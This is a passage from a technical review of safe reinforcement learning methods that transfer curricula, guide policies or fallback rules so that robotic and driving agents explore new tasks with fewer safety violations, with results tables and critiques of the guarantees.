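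The researchers tested SCG in the maze and on two tasks with a simulated car, one of which involved pushing a box. They trained five or ten agents per task, for 1.5 to 3 million steps each. On all three tasks, the median agent finished with zero cost and the highest success rate of any method. Among the methods that achieved this, SCG also had the fewest violations during training, measured by summing how far the average cost exceeded the limit over time.

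Some other methods had as few or fewer violations in the maze but did not learn the task reliably. One of them trained the agent on the final tasks from the start, which may have made it too cautious to attempt them. A low violation count therefore means little unless the agent also learns the task.

The researchers also ran the box-pushing test with parts of the method removed. Skipping both of the first two phases led to the most violations during training and lowered the success rate. When they skipped only the safety phase, most agents still learned the task, but several of the finished policies were unsafe.

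A single policy carries over from one task to the next, and no pretrained critic vetoes its actions. The violation count covers only the tasks the curriculum chose. In the maze, the agent took longer to become safe on the final tasks than agents trained with the other methods, so moving it to those tasks early would have been risky. Koprulu and colleagues offer no guarantee on the number of violations, and they warn that finding safe tasks may take several rounds if the starting tasks are dangerous.

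*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) instead starts with loose constraints and gradually tightens them. This suits training in a simulator, where only the finished agent has to be safe.

### Mixed results in CRAX

A curriculum can also simply move the agent through fixed levels of difficulty. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has such levels in its tasks, which are based on the video game Doom, and training on the levels in order serves as a curriculum. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison using simulated robots and several standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms. It counted an agent as safe if its total cost per episode stayed below 25.

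Researchers trained agents for the hardest level of each of four tasks in three ways. Some agents trained on that level throughout. Others followed a curriculum, spending a third of their steps on each of three levels and keeping their network weights between levels. For the third group, called "transfer", the researchers spent half of the steps training a policy on the hardest level while ignoring the safety cost, then started a safe learning algorithm from its weights for the other half.

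| Task | Effect of the curriculum | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among hazards | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reaching a target with a two-jointed arm | Better performance with all algorithms but one | Cost limit broken with all algorithms but one |
| Walking along a path with hazardous patches | Better performance | Better performance |
| Moving a humanoid under a low ceiling | Better performance | No improvement |

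The curriculum may have helped for reasons that have little to do with safety. On the easiest level of the walking and humanoid tasks, even an agent that ignored costs finished training within the cost limit. The first third of the curriculum therefore gave the agent little reason to avoid hazards, and probably taught it mainly how to move. On the walking task, agents trained only on the hardest level were too cautious and stayed well below the limit. Agents trained with the curriculum may have been less cautious because they learned to walk first.

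The curriculum results also don't show how many violations the agents committed while learning. Tomilin and colleagues measured violations throughout training in a separate experiment, but only for agents trained directly on the easiest level.

The poor transfer results with the robot arm do not count against pretraining a safety critic. SQRL's agent moved to a harder task with both its policy and a critic that could veto actions, whereas the CRAX agents started with a policy that had learned to earn reward regardless of safety. They had to unlearn its dangerous behavior in the remaining half of training, and only one of the algorithms brought the arm back within the limit in that time.

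## Experiments that transfer a safe policy instead of a critic

Researchers can also use the source setting to train a guide policy, which learns to behave safely without a task reward. The guide then steers a learner on the target task by supplying actions, rather than scoring them as a critic does. The recovery policies in Recovery RL also supply actions, but only after a critic rejects an action. A guide can work without a pretrained critic, and the learner can imitate the guide.

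### Guided safe exploration

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trains a guide in a source setting that has safety costs but no task reward. The guide must keep its costs below a limit while earning a reward for the distance it moves at each step and a bonus for varied actions. Guides trained without the movement reward were also safe, but they explored less, and their students took longer to find good policies.

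A policy counts as safe if its average number of unsafe steps per episode stays below the limit. The experiments used limits of 5, 8 and 25, for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A few unsafe steps are therefore acceptable, whereas in SQRL the first failure ends the episode.

On the target task, a new policy called the student learns to reach a goal. The student acts in each episode until the first unsafe step, and then the guide takes over until the episode ends. The guide therefore reacts only after harm has happened, so it would be useless on the ledge, where the first unsafe event is the fall.

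This rule can work where a few unsafe steps are tolerable. An episode incurs no cost before its first unsafe step. From that step on, the expected cost is that of the guide starting from the state where the student left off. If the guide can stay within the cost limit from all such states, so can the pair. But the guide learned mostly from states it reached itself. A student may hand over control at a speed or angle that the guide has never encountered, so the coverage of the training data matters for guides as well as for critics.

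The student needs to see the goal, but the guide has no input for it. A mapping between the two state spaces solves this by deleting the goal readings and passing the rest, such as the distances to hazards, to the guide. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the source setting is also safe on the target task under three conditions:

- both settings have the same actions
- the cost limit on the target task is at least as high
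- states that look the same after the mapping have the same expected future cost, whatever policy the agent follows

Taken literally, the third condition fails in the paper's experiments. A policy that heads straight for the goal will cross a hazard if one lies in the way, so its cost depends on where the goal is. The proof needs the condition only for policies that ignore the goal, as the guide does, so the theorem still holds if the condition is limited to those policies. The theorem still requires the dynamics that affect safety to stay the same.

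The student also earns a bonus for actions that the guide would probably choose. The weight of this bonus rises when the student's policy breaks the cost limit and falls when the policy is safe, much like the weight ν in SQRL. The student therefore imitates the guide closely when its policy is unsafe and is free to pursue the goal otherwise.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each. The hardest task placed eight hazards at new positions in every episode. Guided exploration stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The only other method that did so used an expert that had already learned the target task, but the expert's student did not become safe enough to act alone. Agents that simply started from a pretrained policy were generally no safer than agents that learned from scratch.

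In the simplest environment, the researchers also let only one of the two policies act during training. When the student acted alone, it broke the limit at first but eventually became safe. Training was safe when only the guide acted, but the student did not learn a good, safe policy. A fixed schedule that gradually replaced the guide with the student failed to keep training safe in the two harder environments.

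### Training a guide for unfamiliar dynamics

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that earlier guarantees, including the one for guided exploration, assume that the safety dynamics stay the same between tasks. Their theorem allows the dynamics to differ by up to some distance δ. A policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the source dynamics is safe on the target task if the target dynamics lie within that distance.

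The proof works by making δ large enough to reach the most distant target dynamics under consideration. The theorem therefore gives little information about any particular robot. It provides no way to measure δ, and a policy that is safe over such a wide range may not exist.

To widen the range, Zubia and colleagues disturb the guide's actions during training. Disturbing a command changes the robot's movement, as a heavier body or a more slippery floor would. In one version, random noise makes up a fixed share of every action. In another, an adversary that has learned to raise the safety cost controls that share. If the share is 0.29 and the guide commands full throttle (1) while the adversary commands full reverse (−1), the robot receives 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. To stay safe under this interference, the guide has to leave some margin. A larger disturbance should make the guide safe over a larger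 distance, but a formula linking the two exists only for special cases.

A guide that never moves the robot can satisfy the theorem, because in many environments standing still is safe whatever the robot's mass or the floor's friction. But a student learns nothing useful from such a guide, so Zubia and colleagues also measured how much each guide helped a student.

They first tested the guides alone in the source environments, under 64 combinations of mass and friction ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original values. The table shows the average cost per episode under the worst combination.

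| Environment | Cost limit | No noise | Noise share 0.23 | Noise share 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 863 | 91 | 96 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 537 | 286 | 859 |

Noise made the guide safe under all 64 combinations in the simplest environment. It helped in the second, but not enough to meet the limit, and gave mixed results in the third. The researchers trained only one batch of guides, so the table cannot show which noise level is best.

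They then let the guides help students on the target tasks and compared each student's excess cost in the first round of training with that of a student without a guide. For students with partly random policies, most guides reduced the average excess cost over the 64 combinations, by up to 64%. Under the worst combination, however, every guide raised the excess cost by 19% to 264% compared with learning from scratch. For students with deterministic policies, the excess cost fell by 72% to 92% on average, and nearly all the guides helped even in the worst case.

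Testing a guide alone can be misleading. In the simplest environment, the guide with a noise share of 0.29 never had a cost above 3.2 when tested alone, but in the worst case it raised the excess cost of a partly random student by 195%. One possible reason is that the guide began its own test from ordinary starting positions, whereas a student hands over control just after its first unsafe step, when it may be inside a hazard. A guide that has learned to avoid hazards may never have learned how to get out of one.

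In a longer test with five hazards, the robot was 50% heavier and had half the friction. Unlike a student with an ordinary guide, a student whose guide was trained with noise was safe almost from the start. Training with such disturbances can make a guide far more useful, but this test compared only one pair of guides under one set of dynamics.

### SOOPER's fallback rule

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid waiting for the first unsafe step. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious "prior policy" from a simulator or recorded data. As the agent learns on the target task, an ensemble of neural networks models the dynamics. At step t, the agent may take the action that its new policy proposes only if

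cost so far + γ^t × predicted future cost < budget

The agent takes a proposed action only if the cost so far plus the action's discounted predicted cost stays within the budget. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action. The prediction assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. The algorithm makes the prediction deliberately pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever the networks' predictions differ. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6, it can take an action with a discounted predicted cost of 3, but not one with a discounted predicted cost of 5.

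SOOPER transfers a prior policy and builds a cost critic that scores each action by assuming the prior policy will act from then on. Because the prior policy stays fixed, the critic's scores do not become outdated when the learner changes its behaviour, as those of SQRL's frozen critic can. SOOPER also updates its critic as new data improve the dynamics model.

The new policy learns inside the model. A simulated episode ends when the fallback rule would bring in the prior policy, and the new policy then receives a conservative estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. This encourages the new policy to avoid the fallback whenever it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from these states make the predictions less pessimistic and give the new policy more freedom.

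Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with high probability. The proof has four main assumptions:

- The random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast they change and how complex the dynamics are.
- The true dynamics always lie within the model's stated margin of error.
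- The prior policy meets the budget under all dynamics that the initial model allows.

The last two raise the problem of δ again. If the prior policy comes from a simulator, engineers need a reliable bound on how much the real machine can differ from that simulator.

When every action has a predictable result, the fallback rule keeps the agent within budget, because each permitted action leaves enough of the budget for the prior policy to finish the episode. When outcomes are random, the rule can let the expected cost exceed the budget, as the ledge example shows. If a fall costs 1, the budget is 0.1 and the prior policy always leaves the ledge, the rule permits "stay". An agent that has not fallen has used none of its budget, so the rule permits "stay" again at every later step, even though always staying has an expected cost of more than twice the budget.

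The rule counts costs that have occurred but not risks that the agent took and survived. The ledge is simpler than the smooth systems in the theorem, but a smooth version of it would have the same problem. This problem matters less when costs are small and frequent, such as time spent in a forbidden area, because the running total then reflects the agent's behaviour more closely.

To test SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, then continued learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training in all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. It also stayed within budget when it learned from camera images and when its prior policy came from recorded data.

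The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simple physics simulator. In five separate training runs, the real car stayed within its cost budget and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. Because the car was still learning and its dynamics differed from the simulator's, this is evidence of safe exploration under new dynamics. The test combined a policy with a critic, so it doesn't show that transferring a policy alone would work.

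### An adaptive teacher for lane changing

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies guided exploration to a simulated car changing lanes on a highway. The guide, which the paper calls the teacher, learns in a simpler traffic environment where it is rewarded only for moving. On the target task, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode once the safety cost exceeds a threshold.

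This cost gives the teacher some time to step in before a crash. It rises when the gap to another car is shorter than the distance the learner's car travels in 1.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second that distance is 24 metres, so a gap of 12 metres gives a cost of 0.5.

During training, the threshold rises and gives the student more freedom if the teacher has recently controlled less than a set share of the steps, and falls if the teacher has controlled more. A share of 5% worked best. A weakness of this rule is that raising the threshold itself reduces the number of interventions, so the threshold may keep rising even if the student hasn't improved.

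The table compares crash rates after training. In the last column, the surrounding cars follow paths recorded on a real highway.

| Method | Crashes in medium simulated traffic | Crashes in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive teacher | 1% | 9% |
| Expert intervention | 3% | 11% |
| Teacher's policy, trained further | 3% | 10% |
| Constrained learning from scratch (PPO) | 5% | 15% |
| Constrained learning from scratch (SAC) | 8% | 39% |

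In recorded traffic, the adaptive teacher was barely safer than the much simpler method of training the teacher's policy further. Some crashes may have occurred because the recorded cars could not react to the learner, but this limitation applied to every method.

The teacher alone crashed in 1% of episodes in medium simulated traffic, compared with 75% for an untrained student, so the teacher's safe behaviour had already transferred. Further learning mainly increased the car's average speed, from 18.8 to 21.8 metres per second, and gave it better gaps. But letting the teacher take over was not enough to make the student safe. When Huang and colleagues removed the adaptive threshold, the reward for agreeing with the teacher and the weighting of the teacher's data, the crash rate rose to between 34% and 39%. They prove a limit on how far the mixed policy's return can differ from the teacher's,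 but they offer no formal safety guarantee.

### A certificate for the source task only

Learning a new task can make an agent forget how to do the old one safely. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by limiting how far training can move the policy's weights. The method starts with a safe source policy and a label for every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. It then finds a range around each weight. Any policy whose weights all stay within these ranges is certified to prefer a safe action wherever an unsafe one exists. During training on the new task, the method moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

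The algorithm checks the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. When there are two safe actions, this total must exceed two-thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one-third, while the unsafe actions together have less than one-third, so the most likely action is safe.

On a four-by-four version of Frozen Lake, the new task had holes in different places. All the adapted agents learned to cross the new lake. When they returned to the old one, those trained with SafeAdapt were safe in every run, compared with 10% of runs for ordinary training and 60% for a standard method of reducing forgetting.

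The certificate does not cover the new holes, so an agent can fall into them while it learns. It also holds only if the agent always takes its most likely action, whereas a learning agent usually explores by choosing actions at random. SafeAdapt therefore preserves safety on the source task but does not make exploration of the target task safe. It needs a finite list of states, which rules out most robots unless engineers divide the robots' positions and speeds into discrete steps.

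### Policies and critics on an unfamiliar task

A critic scores every action, but the score may be meaningless if its training data contained nothing similar. A guide instead gives each action a probability, which reflects what the guide usually does as well as how dangerous the action is. If a guide always passes obstacles on the left, it gives passing on the right a low probability, although both may be equally safe. A student that learns to imitate the guide is then penalized for passing on the right. In the method of Huang and colleagues, with an imitation weight of 1, an action lowers the student's reward by 0.7 if the guide gives it a probability of 0.5, and by 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, whether or not the action is dangerous.

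A guide always supplies an alternative action, whereas SQRL's critic needs the task policy to propose a safe one. But the agent also needs a way to decide when to use the guide. Yang and colleagues use it after an unsafe step, Huang and colleagues decide by the gap between cars, and Wendl and colleagues train a cost critic to decide.

When the dynamics change, a guide's action may still be right even though a critic's score is wrong. If the ledge becomes more slippery, a frozen critic may still allow "stay", as the dynamics-error bound implies, but a guide that always leaves remains safe. If the path off the ledge becomes icy instead, the guide will keep taking it, and a frozen critic may also miss the danger. Engineers can at least compare the critic's scores with the failures that follow, whereas the guide's output contains no prediction to check.

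None of these experiments compares a transferred guide directly with a transferred safety critic. Yang and colleagues, Zubia and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues do not test their guides against SQRL or a similar method. Wendl and colleagues compare SOOPER with the intervention method of Wagener and colleagues, but both methods combine a backup policy with predictions of cost. Anisimov and colleagues compare guided exploration with methods that block actions, but only on their assumptions and guarantees.

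A direct comparison would train a guide and a critic on the same source data, then pair each with the same untrained learner under both familiar and altered dynamics. Much of what this requires already exists, because the algorithm that trains Yang and colleagues' guide also trains a safety critic, which their method does not transfer with the guide.
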